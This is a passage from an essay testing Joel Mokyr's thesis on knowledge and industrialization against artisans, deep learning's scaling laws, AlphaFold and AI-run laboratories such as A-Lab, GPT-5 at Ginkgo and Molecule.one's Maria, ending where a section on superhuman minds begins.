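Squicciarini and Voigtländer say that France was arguably ahead of Britain in theoretical knowledge when industrialization began, yet Britain led in turning such knowledge into techniques. This is awkward for the view that science was the main cause of industrialization, but less so for Mokyr, who does not attribute Britain's early lead to greater knowledge of nature.

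According to the historian David Wootton, most historians of science go further than Ó Gráda. In *Joel Mokyr's economy of ideas*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, he says they deny that there was a scientific revolution in the seventeenth century and regard modern science as a creation of the nineteenth. On this view, science came too late to cause the Industrial Revolution, and machines such as the steam engine came from tinkering. Wootton is describing his opponents, so they might put it differently. He sides with Mokyr and argues that the new machines required mechanics who knew about Newton's way of experimenting and Robert Boyle's work on air pressure. But he also thinks Mokyr underrates the printing press, which made this shared knowledge possible and which, he admits, was itself a product of tinkering.

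### Could artisans have done it alone?

Maxine Berg and Liliane Hilaire-Pérez, two historians of technology, objected that Mokyr had undervalued artisans. Artisans copied and improved one another's products and moved between countries, and the two historians thought this could keep progress going by itself. In *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution* (2007), Mokyr concedes that he had not treated artisans as a driving force and that his account of how knowledge spread may have focused too much on a small elite. But he denies that imitation would have been enough.

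His main argument is historical. Skilled artisans had existed for centuries and moved around Europe since long before 1700, but no industrial revolution followed. India and China had many of them too. Something else must have changed after 1750, and Mokyr thinks it was the supply of new knowledge from outside the crafts. Without it, he writes, a society of artisans "will eventually revert to a technological equilibrium". France is again an example. It had plenty of skilled craftsmen but for decades seemed unable to build the steam engines that Britain built.

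Mokyr also gives a reason to expect artisans to run out of improvements. They usually know one trade very well, so they can refine its methods, but they are badly placed to notice a useful trick in an unrelated trade or to find out why their own methods work. They may also have an interest in keeping things as they are. In Lyon, fewer than 1 percent of weavers were using the Falcon loom thirty years after its invention.

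The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because it depends on artisans in 1750 being much like artisans in 1600. Kelly and colleagues describe metalworking skills that had been accumulating for centuries, and better roads and waterways that let each region specialize in what it did best. If there were more toolmakers by 1750, with better tools and bigger markets, craft skill had changed too and could be part of the explanation. Mokyr's point that artisans in different trades didn't learn from one another is more convincing, and the *Encyclopédie* was partly an attempt to solve that problem.

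Mokyr makes other concessions that matter more for his thesis. He grants that natural philosophers did not know enough to solve most of industry's urgent problems, and that many early inventions, especially in textiles, came from dexterity, intuition and experience. He also doubts that the large literature on farming raised harvests in the short run. The first successes, he writes, came where "progress could be secured even without a wide epistemic base". His claim that techniques stall without an understanding of why they work therefore applies only to harder problems, and to the period after the easy ones had run out.

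### Is the thesis true by definition?

In the same reply, Mokyr says that artisanal knowledge is "very much part of" his concept of propositional knowledge. This strengthens the objection that such a broad base makes his thesis impossible to refute. If a clockmaker widens the base of his technique by finding that one kind of brass wears badly, then so does anyone who learns something from a bad trial. People rarely improve a technique without learning something about it, so almost every improvement would come with a wider base, and the thesis would amount to little more than the claim that people learn as they go.

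The objection does not defeat the claim that techniques with wider bases improve faster, as long as historians measure the width of the base separately from the pace of improvement. Even then, a defender can argue in a circle by choosing afterwards which knowledge mattered, for example by setting aside Beighton's steam-engine table only because no improvement followed. A fair reason to set it aside is that it contained nothing about fuel, which anyone could have pointed out in 1718.

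Koschnick's method largely avoids this. He measures what a title borrowed by comparing it only with earlier works, and its influence by comparing it with later ones, so the result could have gone against Mokyr. But his index measures resemblance to scientific writing, not understanding, so an author who borrowed a false theory could score highly. A book of reliable engine tables might score badly, even though Mokyr would count the tables as propositional knowledge, because Koschnick classed works by subject and would probably have counted the book as technical.

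A better measure would be how well people could predict what would happen if they changed a technique in ways nobody had yet tried. Let $p_i$ be the predicted effect of change $i$, $a_i$ the actual effect, and $\bar a$ the average actual effect. Then the width of the base could be

$$W = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (p_i - a_i)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}.$$

Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average effect every time scores 0. Suppose four changes to an engine alter its fuel economy by −10, 0, 10 and 20 percent. An engineer who predicted −5, 0, 5 and 15 percent scores 0.85. An engineer whose theory led him to predict 20, 10, 0 and −10 percent scores −3, which is worse than if he had used no theory and predicted the average of 5 percent each time.

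This would settle several disputes about what belongs in the base. A table would count for as much as a theory if it predicted equally well, and an artisan's feel for his materials would count if he could say beforehand what a change would do. A false theory would lower the score however elaborate it was, which removes the difficulty with humours. To test Mokyr's claim, a historian could score the trades described in the *Encyclopédie* by what their practitioners could predict in about 1770, then see how much each improved over the next fifty years for a given amount of effort. Mokyr would be wrong if the trades with low scores improved as quickly as those with high scores.

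Some dated predictions survive, such as Watt's estimate in his 1782 patent of what expansion would save, and Palmer's limit of 44 million. But inventors are more likely to preserve and publish the predictions that came true, so a fair sample would have to come from notebooks and letters written before the trials. Most artisans never wrote down what they expected, so their predictions would be the hardest to score, but leaving them out would bias the test in Mokyr's favour.

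## Deep learning: fast improvement with little theory

Deep learning, the method behind chatbots and image generators, fits Mokyr's thesis poorly. Researchers usually have to build a new design to find out whether it works, and they often cannot explain the result. Yet by most estimates the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls severalfold every year.

### What training does

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large ones have hundreds of billions. To train a language model, engineers feed a piece of text into the network, which outputs a probability for each possible next word. A score called the loss measures how far off it was. If the right word got a probability of one half, the loss is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, and if it got one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The training program then works out how a small change in each parameter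 would affect the loss, and moves them all slightly in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss, and $\eta$ for the step size, called the learning rate. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Researchers can inspect everything in a neural network, including every parameter and loss. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) says that networks are hard to understand because they are complex. It calls present understanding "primitive" and says that people found most training methods by trial and error.

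Nobody has fully explained why networks do well on examples they were not trained on. A curve with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through ten points and still swing wildly between them. Classical statistics suggests that a network with far more parameters than it needs to fit its data could do the same, but in practice such networks do much better than the classical theory can guarantee. Many theorists think training favours simple patterns, though they can define "simple" precisely only in special cases. Practitioners also can't explain many of their own choices. Most train language models with Adam, a refinement of the rule above that adjusts the step separately for each parameter, and it remains unclear why Adam works better.

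### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley won an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in his acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). He meant that researchers relied more and more on tricks that worked well but they hardly understood.

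Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, called Rahimi's comparison to alchemy insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*. He argued that engineers had almost always built things before anyone had a theory of them, and he compared staying with well-understood methods to searching under a streetlight. The Windows on Theory blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) takes its title from that image. Its author had some sympathy with Rahimi, since he often compares cryptography before Claude Shannon to alchemy when he teaches it.

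Mokyr would accept LeCun's history, because he also says the epistemic base is usually narrow when an invention first appears. Mokyr's claim is about how easily people improve the invention while the base stays narrow, and LeCun's argument does not address that.

LeCun and Rahimi disagreed less than their language suggests. LeCun wrote in the abstract of a later talk, printed in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning*, that the field would benefit greatly from better theory. Rahimi, in *Response to Yann LeCun*, denied that a lack of theory was the problem and said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, so that researchers could explain their insights to newcomers. According to Live Science's *Google AI Expert*, he and his colleagues proposed in 2018 that anyone with a new algorithm should delete its parts one at a time and check whether it still works. In Mokyr's terms,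 Rahimi was asking for lower access costs and a more reliable record of what matters.

### What theorists could explain by 2026

Simon and colleagues believe a theory is coming, but they still describe the training and use of large models as "more alchemy than science". Existing theory covers separate pieces of the process.

One piece of the theory concerns the learning rate, $\eta$. If the loss is shaped like a valley with curvature $s$, each training step multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta s$. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, that factor is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but ends up closer to it. With a curvature of 25 the factor is −1.5, and each step ends up further away. Steps start to diverge when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$, which is 20 in this example. In 2021 researchers who used the whole training set at every step found that the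 curvature climbs to about $2/\eta$ and then stays there, while the loss keeps falling. Theorists have since worked out why the curvature stops climbing, but for realistic networks they do not know why it climbs.

Another piece of theory saves a lot of money in choosing the learning rate for a large network. The best learning rate usually falls as a network gets wider (has more units in each layer), so the best rate for a small network is usually too high for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how the learning rate and the starting parameters must change with width so that a very wide network keeps learning useful features. With their adjustment, the best setting on a narrow network is also nearly the best on a wide one. If a full training run costs \$50 million, comparing twenty learning rates at full size would cost \$1 billion. Comparing them on networks that cost a thousandth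 as much to train would cost \$1 million. The mathematics strictly applies only to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it does not fully explain how well the method works at practical sizes.

Interpretability researchers look inside trained networks for the parts that produce their behaviour. They have found many, but Simon and colleagues consider the field largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. Knowing what some parts of a network do may help explain a particular failure, but it is far from a rule for designing a better one.

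### Scaling laws

Developers have improved networks largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that this has reduced the need for explanations, because the gains from scale have become predictable while the search for explanations remains uncertain.

The predictions come from scaling laws, which are curves that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained a range of small networks and found, roughly,

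$$L(C) = 1.9 + a\,C^{-0.093},$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing and $a$ is a constant. The 1.9 is a floor that no amount of computing would remove, since even a perfect model cannot always guess the next word. Ten times as much computing multiplies the rest of the loss by $10^{-0.093}$, or about 0.81. A model with a loss of 3.9 is 2.0 above the floor, so ten times as much computing should bring it down to about 3.5. To halve the gap and reach 2.9, its developers would need $2^{1/0.093}$, or about 1,700, times as much. This is the concave curve from Mokyr's argument, with computing in place of inventive effort.

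Nobody can derive the exponent from theory. A well-known earlier study, which used different data and split text into pieces differently, got an exponent of 0.154, which reduces the 1,700 to about 90. Simon and colleagues compare scaling laws to Kepler's and Boyle's laws, which people also found by measurement before anyone could explain them.

Scaling laws still guide design. With a fixed computing budget, a company can train a large network on less text or a smaller one on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any extra computing to enlarge the network. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and text should grow in equal proportion, so a company with a hundred times the computing should train a network ten times as large on ten times as much text. Later researchers traced Kaplan's mistake partly to the small networks he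 had tested. Smeaton had guarded against this kind of error by checking his model wheels against real mills. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the corrected rule reduced the computing needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 budgets, assuming that developers had been following the old one.

### How fast and at what cost

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. On this scale, capability rises with the logarithm of the computing $F$ that developers used for training:

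$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

Better algorithms raise $b$, because they get more capability from the same amount of computing. Ho and colleagues estimated $k$ at 0.168 and found that $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 each year ($e^{0.297/0.168}$).

This estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1, which means no improvement, to 50. Most of the uncertainty is in $k$, which Ho and colleagues could measure only on three families of Meta's LLaMA models. Two families imply a yearly factor of about 4 or 5 and the newest implies 20, and the researchers do not know why. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, they got a factor of 9, with a range of 3 to 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools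 four other estimates and gets a factor of about 2.5, but the main estimate it uses is for the cost of running a model rather than training it.

Even a 2.5-fold improvement each year is fast. At that rate, a 4.5-fold gain takes about 20 months, while the best Cornish engines took 29 years to improve their fuel economy that much.

Mokyr, however, claims that improvement on a narrow base is both slow and costly. *Efficiency vs Capability* also reports that OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3 times a year, and that staff at AI laboratories in general grew about 2.4 times a year after late 2022. Not all of these people do research, but efficiency seems to have grown only slightly faster than the number of people employed to improve it. Deep learning is therefore strong evidence against the claim that such improvement is slow, but only weak evidence that it isn't costly.

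### Can cheap trials replace understanding?

The simplest explanation for this pace is that deep learning researchers can quickly find out whether something works, so they do not need to know why. A small training run is cheap and fast, and a computer scores the result. Canners had to store thousands of tins for months to find out whether one recipe worked.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, trace this way of working to the late 1980s. AI researchers had spent three decades arguing over competing theories of thought, and funders lost patience. The American government then pushed the field towards benchmarks, shared tests that score a program on its accuracy alone. Koch and Peterson argue that this change was largely responsible for AI's most dramatic progress, and that this challenges the belief that science needs basic research. If they are right,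 the case refutes Mokyr's thesis as a general rule, though poorly understood techniques could still stall where trials are slow or expensive.

But a trial on a small network helps only if its result also holds for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by doing roughly what Rahimi had asked for, changing one part of a small network at a time. Most changes cut the computing needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together cut it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7, so testing the parts separately overstates their combined effect.

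The most valuable change was from the LSTM, a design that takes in text one word at a time, to the transformer, which compares all the words in a passage at once. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that even an early transformer would need about 350 times less at 2023 budgets, but the extrapolation is very long because their largest networks had only about 29 million parameters. The transformer and the corrected scaling rule account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

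A researcher with only a small network would still have noticed the transformer's eightfold advantage. But they could miss an idea that helps only in large networks and does nothing, or even harm, in small ones. A good idea can also fail a trial because the settings were wrong. Researchers long believed that the plain training rule was much worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found that careful tuning nearly closes the gap.

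### Do scaling laws count as understanding?

A defender of Mokyr can reply that deep learning has a wide epistemic base. Its researchers have scaling laws, a good deal of optimization theory and statistics, and thousands of published benchmark results. Mokyr counts even a list of the techniques that work as propositional knowledge, and deep learning has a better list than any other trade has had.

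On that definition the case fits the thesis, but so would almost any other. A stricter test is whether researchers can predict what an untried change will do. They predict the effect of a tenfold increase in computing well, but usually not the effect of a new architecture or optimizer. Their base is therefore wide for changes of scale and narrow for changes of design. A scaling law resembles Beighton's table, which a mine owner could use to decide what size of engine to order, but not to work out how to build one that burned less coal.

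If Mokyr is right, scaling should bring steady gains while new designs bring irregular ones. Gundlach and colleagues find long periods of small refinements between rare large jumps. Another jump may have come after their data end. Ho and colleagues found that capability grew roughly twice as fast from the spring of 2024. That was several months before the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They think these models helped progress run slightly ahead of the earlier trend after September 2024. Their method for detecting an acceleration gave a false positive in 38 percent of simulations, but a separate measure, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, shows a similar change in 2024.

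As with the steam engine, some of the improvements came shortly after new knowledge of a quantity. Hoffmann's measurements and Yang's theory are the clearest examples.

### When the largest runs become too expensive to repeat

The two explanations predict different outcomes if companies can no longer afford many of their largest training runs. If cheap trials have been substituting for understanding, progress should slow for ideas that help only at large scale, because nobody could afford to test enough of them. Ideas that work equally well in small networks should keep coming. If scaling laws and the theory around them are a sufficient base, researchers should be able to pick the right ideas from small runs, and progress at large scale should continue with few failures.

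Gundlach and colleagues expect that limits on computing would make new algorithms harder to discover and harder to benefit from. These two effects are easy to confuse. Because the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, a company that only trains bigger transformers seems to improve its algorithms by 63 percent a year when compared with the LSTM, but by zero when compared with a recent transformer. If budgets stopped growing, the 63 percent would disappear even if researchers were inventing as much as before. A fair test would compare new designs with a recent one, using a fixed and large amount of computing.

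Researchers' forecasts from before each large run would also help, especially for changes of design, but companies have commercial reasons to keep these private. The test may also come too late. Simon and colleagues expect that within about a decade theorists will solve problems such as predicting the exponents of scaling laws. If theorists succeed before budgets level off, steady progress afterwards would be weak evidence that the measured laws had been enough without an explanation.

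## Protein structures and AI-run laboratories: prediction and measurement

Few people can explain why a neural network works, but scientists now use neural networks to learn about proteins, enzymes and chemical reactions. If these systems could work out how nature behaves without experiments, they would remove the slowest part of widening an epistemic base. So it matters how much of their results came from old measurements, how much from calculation and how much from new experiments.

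### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but measuring one shape takes months or years. By 2021 they had measured the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins and had sequences for billions, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021). At six months each, those measurements would have taken about 50,000 years of laboratory work.

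Physicists know the forces that fold a protein, so in principle they could calculate its shape from its sequence. In practice the simulations take too much computing even for medium-sized proteins, and the models of the forces are not accurate enough. By around 2010 researchers had begun turning to statistics instead, as *Starting at Go* recounts.

The statistics rely on evolution. Suppose the 12th and 85th amino acids in a chain touch once the protein has folded. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller, so over millions of years the two tend to change together. Researchers can find such pairs by lining up the sequences of related proteins from many species, without knowing anything about the forces that fold the protein.

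AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's neural network, starts from such a line-up and keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids, or 10,000 entries for a chain of 100. The network repeatedly uses each to update the other. It also compares pairs in threes, because distances have to be consistent. If amino acid A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. A second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at one point and moves and turns each into place. The network then runs the whole calculation again with its own result as an extra input.

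In 2020 DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest that biologists have run every two years since 1994. Entrants predict shapes that laboratories have recently measured but not published. From the mid-1990s to 2016 the predictions had improved slowly, and difficult proteins remained out of reach, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. A common measure of the error is

$$\text{r.m.s.d.} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2},$$

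where $d_i$ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of amino acid $i$. Leaving out the worst 5 percent of each chain, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms and the next best entrant's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Nearly two thirds of AlphaFold's predictions were as good as experimental structures, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, write as members of the assessment team and call the result astonishing. AlphaFold also did well outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 chains that entered the public archive after its training data ended.

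AlphaFold needed the old measurements because it was trained by comparing its predictions with measured shapes. DeepMind then ran a trained network on about 350,000 sequences, kept the predictions scored as most reliable, and trained a new network on these together with the measured shapes. The new network was considerably more accurate, without any new measurements. But the first network's predictions were useful for training only because it had learned from measured shapes. The physics of folding helped less. AlphaFold's last step uses a conventional model of the forces to correct impossible bonds, and this does not make the overall shape more accurate.

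### Does prediction count as a base?

Mokyr's definition of the epistemic base includes regularities that nobody can explain, so AlphaFold widens it. AlphaFold also lowers what Mokyr calls access costs. A free database now has predicted shapes for almost every known protein, according to *Resurgence of magnetic resonance techniques in the era of AlphaFold*. Each prediction includes an estimate of its accuracy. These estimates have a correlation of 0.76 with the true accuracy, so users have a fair idea of which predictions to distrust.

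AlphaFold does less well on the stricter test of predicting what an untried change would do. Newly discovered natural proteins usually resemble those in its training data in some way, but harmful mutations pose a different problem. DeepMind has cautioned that AlphaFold is not expected to predict an unfolded shape when a mutation would make the protein unfold. A doctor investigating why a mutation causes disease might therefore get almost the same predicted structure for the healthy and faulty proteins.

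AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind published in 2024, can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules. Its developers acknowledged that it usually predicts one still shape, although many proteins work by moving. For example, enzymes called E3 ubiquitin ligases are open when empty and closed when they hold another molecule, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed shape in both cases. It also sometimes predicts an ordered structure for parts of a protein that have no fixed shape. These failures probably come from the data it was trained on, because experimenters have mostly measured proteins that weren't moving.

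### The A-Lab's new materials

In 2023 a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted in 17 days. The targets came from calculations, and software trained on published recipes chose the ingredients. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and other software identified the products from their X-ray patterns.

In 2024 Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and other chemists re-examined the results and concluded that the A-Lab had not made any new materials. They thought it had probably made a known compound in about two thirds of the claimed successes. The calculations had predicted crystals in which two metals occupy separate, regular positions. In a furnace, however, similar metals often mix at random over the same positions, and the two arrangements can give very similar X-ray patterns. An experienced crystallographer would have suspected such mixing,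 but the software did not check for it.

*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) covers the criticism of the A-Lab and the team's later correction. The count is now 36 of 57, according to *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, a Chinese news report from IT之家. The A-Lab did produce new measurements, so the dispute is about how to interpret them.

### GPT-5 and 29,527 mixtures

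Language models have since taken over more of the planning. Biologists can make proteins without living cells by mixing DNA with lysate (the contents of broken-open bacteria) and chemicals such as salts and sugars. The ingredients interact, so changing them one at a time works badly. Twenty ingredients at three amounts each would give about 3.5 billion mixtures.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company. GPT-5 designed mixtures to make a protein that glows green, robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. The robots tested 29,527 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The best mixture made the protein for \$422 a gram, compared with \$698 for the cheapest recipe then known, which Olsen and colleagues had published in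 2025. The best mixture also produced 27 percent more protein per litre than that recipe.

GPT-5 designed its first round without example recipes or results. Before anyone gave it Olsen's paper, it suggested several of the cheap ingredients critical to Olsen's success. It most likely got these ideas from the biochemistry in its training text, so here old data gave the search a good start.

Ginkgo's staff loaded the robots, wrote all their protocols, and bought ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for. In the first round, repeats of the same mixture could differ by more than 40 percent, which GPT-5 noted in its laboratory notebook. The staff changed some of the solutions so that the robots could dispense them accurately, and typical variation fell to 17 percent.

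The largest jump came in the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools, more detailed results and Olsen's paper, and Ginkgo had improved its lysate and DNA. Because these changes coincided, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

The costs give some idea of who contributed what. At \$422 a gram and 3.04 grams per litre, a litre of the new mixture costs about \$1,283, compared with \$1,676 for Olsen's. The chemicals account for only about \$64 of the \$393 difference. The rest comes from using less lysate and DNA, and the standard protocol, not GPT-5, apparently set those amounts. GPT-5 may still deserve much of the credit for getting more protein out of less lysate. But Olsen's figures come from another laboratory, and a fairer comparison would test his recipe with Ginkgo's improved lysate.

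When prompted, GPT-5 listed patterns in the data and possible reasons for them. In the last round, for instance, mixtures with spermidine made about twice as much protein as those without, and GPT-5 proposed that spermidine stabilizes nucleic acids. Smith and colleagues consider such explanations plausible but untested. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) adds that the method still needs to be validated on other proteins. In an early test of one of the mixtures, only six of twelve other proteins were made in amounts that were easy to see.

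Prior knowledge can save attempts even in a simple task. In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories* (2026), a robot mixed dyes to match a target colour, with 48 attempts in each of six runs. A language model needed fewer attempts than Bayesian optimization, a standard statistical search method, though six runs are too few to say how large the advantage is.

### A useful additive and an unforeseen reaction

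In spring 2026 OpenAI connected GPT-5.4 to Maria, Molecule.one's chemistry AI, which has its own robotic laboratory. GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals, and chemists chose four from the top of the list. One proposal was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO to a Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction drug chemists use to join carbon to nitrogen. The reaction works poorly with primary sulfonamides, a group of compounds important in medicine.

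Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that the average yield rose from 16.6 to 25.2 percent, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30 percent rose from 15.6 to 37.5 percent. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand with 14 pairs of starting materials, and TEMPO helped in 11. The chemists had also corrected the plans, for example by ruling out a solvent that might react with some of the oxidants.

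OpenAI lists why the additive works among the questions still to investigate, but the second round showed that a much cheaper relative of TEMPO worked almost as well. Like the early dye-makers, Maria's users could extend a poorly understood technique because trials were cheap, though finding this substitute did not take a long search. Experiments supported two of the other three proposals and disproved one, so a proposal could pass both GPT-5.4's ranking and the chemists' selection and still be wrong.

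A later project shows more clearly what the planning can miss. In October 2026 Google and Molecule.one asked Gemini 4 Argon, working with Maria, for a valuable new reaction. According to UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction*, Gemini had a detailed plan within three days for removing a nitrogen atom from a molecule and joining two common building blocks through carbon. Chemists adjusted the plan, and robots ran 384 experiments, almost all of which failed.

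Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients in nearly every experiment were incompatible. Neither they nor the AI had foreseen this, much as Bosch had not foreseen what hydrogen would do to his steel tubes. One experiment that avoided this problem had worked. With a replacement ingredient and other changes, the reaction succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts, and then in six of seven when everything took place in a single container. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting materials. The AI had also misread some of the papers it cited.

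The project took a month, which is very fast for a new reaction. But the missing fact was how two particular substances behave together, and the team learned it by mixing them. Human judgement was also necessary, as in the other laboratory systems that *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews. People choose the goals and tools of such systems, and experts must decide whether the results mean anything.

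### An enzyme with no known job

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, used them to search old data instead. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), it reported finding something similar to CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. About 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed short DNA repeats in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for a known enzyme and a gene for an unknown protein. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) says the agent spotted the repeats by eye.

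Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work. Their first experiments suggest that the system, which they named ART, may be programmable like CRISPR, but they do not know what it does in nature. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in a comment Anthropic released.

Within days, Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, questioned whether Claude had made the discovery independently. His team had been sharing its research with Claude, and the announced finding matched the team's work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre said his team had studied the system for four years without publishing and had used Claude regularly for the last three, according to Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır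 çalışan biyolog açıkladı*. He said the team's work might have partly guided the model.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its biologists could not see users' records. The first point does not address Mestre's work, which was unpublished. The other two would answer him if true, but outsiders cannot easily check them. A Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system, which is some evidence that a good search could find such systems without help.

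The discovery of ART, whoever noticed it first, depended on DNA that other scientists had already collected and sequenced. Claude's agents searched the sequences much faster than a person could, but finding the genes did not show what they do.

### Mathematics without a laboratory

A mathematician can check a proof without measuring anything, so calculation should go furthest in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

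Nobody yet knows how many of the proofs are right. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. A company representative said OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. An independent panel of mathematicians advised on the release but has not endorsed the findings.

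Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the formal statement is the problem people wanted to solve or that the result is new. OpenAI staff misjudged novelty in October 2025, when they announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers, which the mathematician who kept the list of problems had missed. This was still useful, but in Mokyr's terms GPT-5 had lowered access costs without adding any knowledge.

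A correct proof may also be hard to learn from. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. If Lean has checked such a proof, mathematicians can be confident that the theorem is true but may not get any ideas from it for proving the next one. Such a theorem would resemble a singleton technique, about which people know only that it works.

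Proofs can replace experiments only where people already have equations that describe nature well. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The model took about 88 hours, plus 17 for formal checking, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Even if the proof is right, only measurement can show how closely water follows the equations. Two mathematicians alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies. As with ART, part of the dispute is whether old data included other people's unpublished work.

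### Where the knowledge came from

| Case | Old data | Calculation | New measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | About 100,000 measured shapes, many DNA and protein sequences | Training, partly on the network's own predictions | None to make a prediction |
| A-Lab | Published recipes | Choice of target materials | X-ray patterns of the products |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | Biochemistry in the training text, Olsen's recipe | Design and analysis of each round | 29,527 mixtures |
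| GPT-5.4 and Maria | Published chemistry | Thousands of ranked proposals | 10,080 reactions, plus repeats by hand |
| Gemini 4 and Maria | Published chemistry | Design and analysis of experiments | Rounds of 384, 96 and 7 experiments |
| ART enzymes | A DNA database | A 21-hour search | First laboratory tests |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | Published mathematics | Proofs and formal checks | None |

Every system in the table drew on old data. AlphaFold needed no new measurements because biologists had already measured about 100,000 protein structures and recorded them in a standard form in a public archive. The chemists working with Maria had no comparable record of which ingredients spoil each other, partly because chemists seldom publish failed reactions. A later model could learn from the failed experiments of October 2026 if Molecule.one shares the results.

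## Would a superhuman mind have the understanding at once?

People set the goals of the AI systems in the last section and checked their results. Suppose instead that a machine could read everything ever written, reason better than any scientist, and do a year's thinking in an hour. How much of the missing epistemic base it would have on its first day depends on why the knowledge is missing. Some facts are already on record, but nobody has put them together. Others could be calculated from known laws, but nobody has done so. The rest do not follow from anything on record, so somebody has to measure them.

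### Facts that nobody has connected

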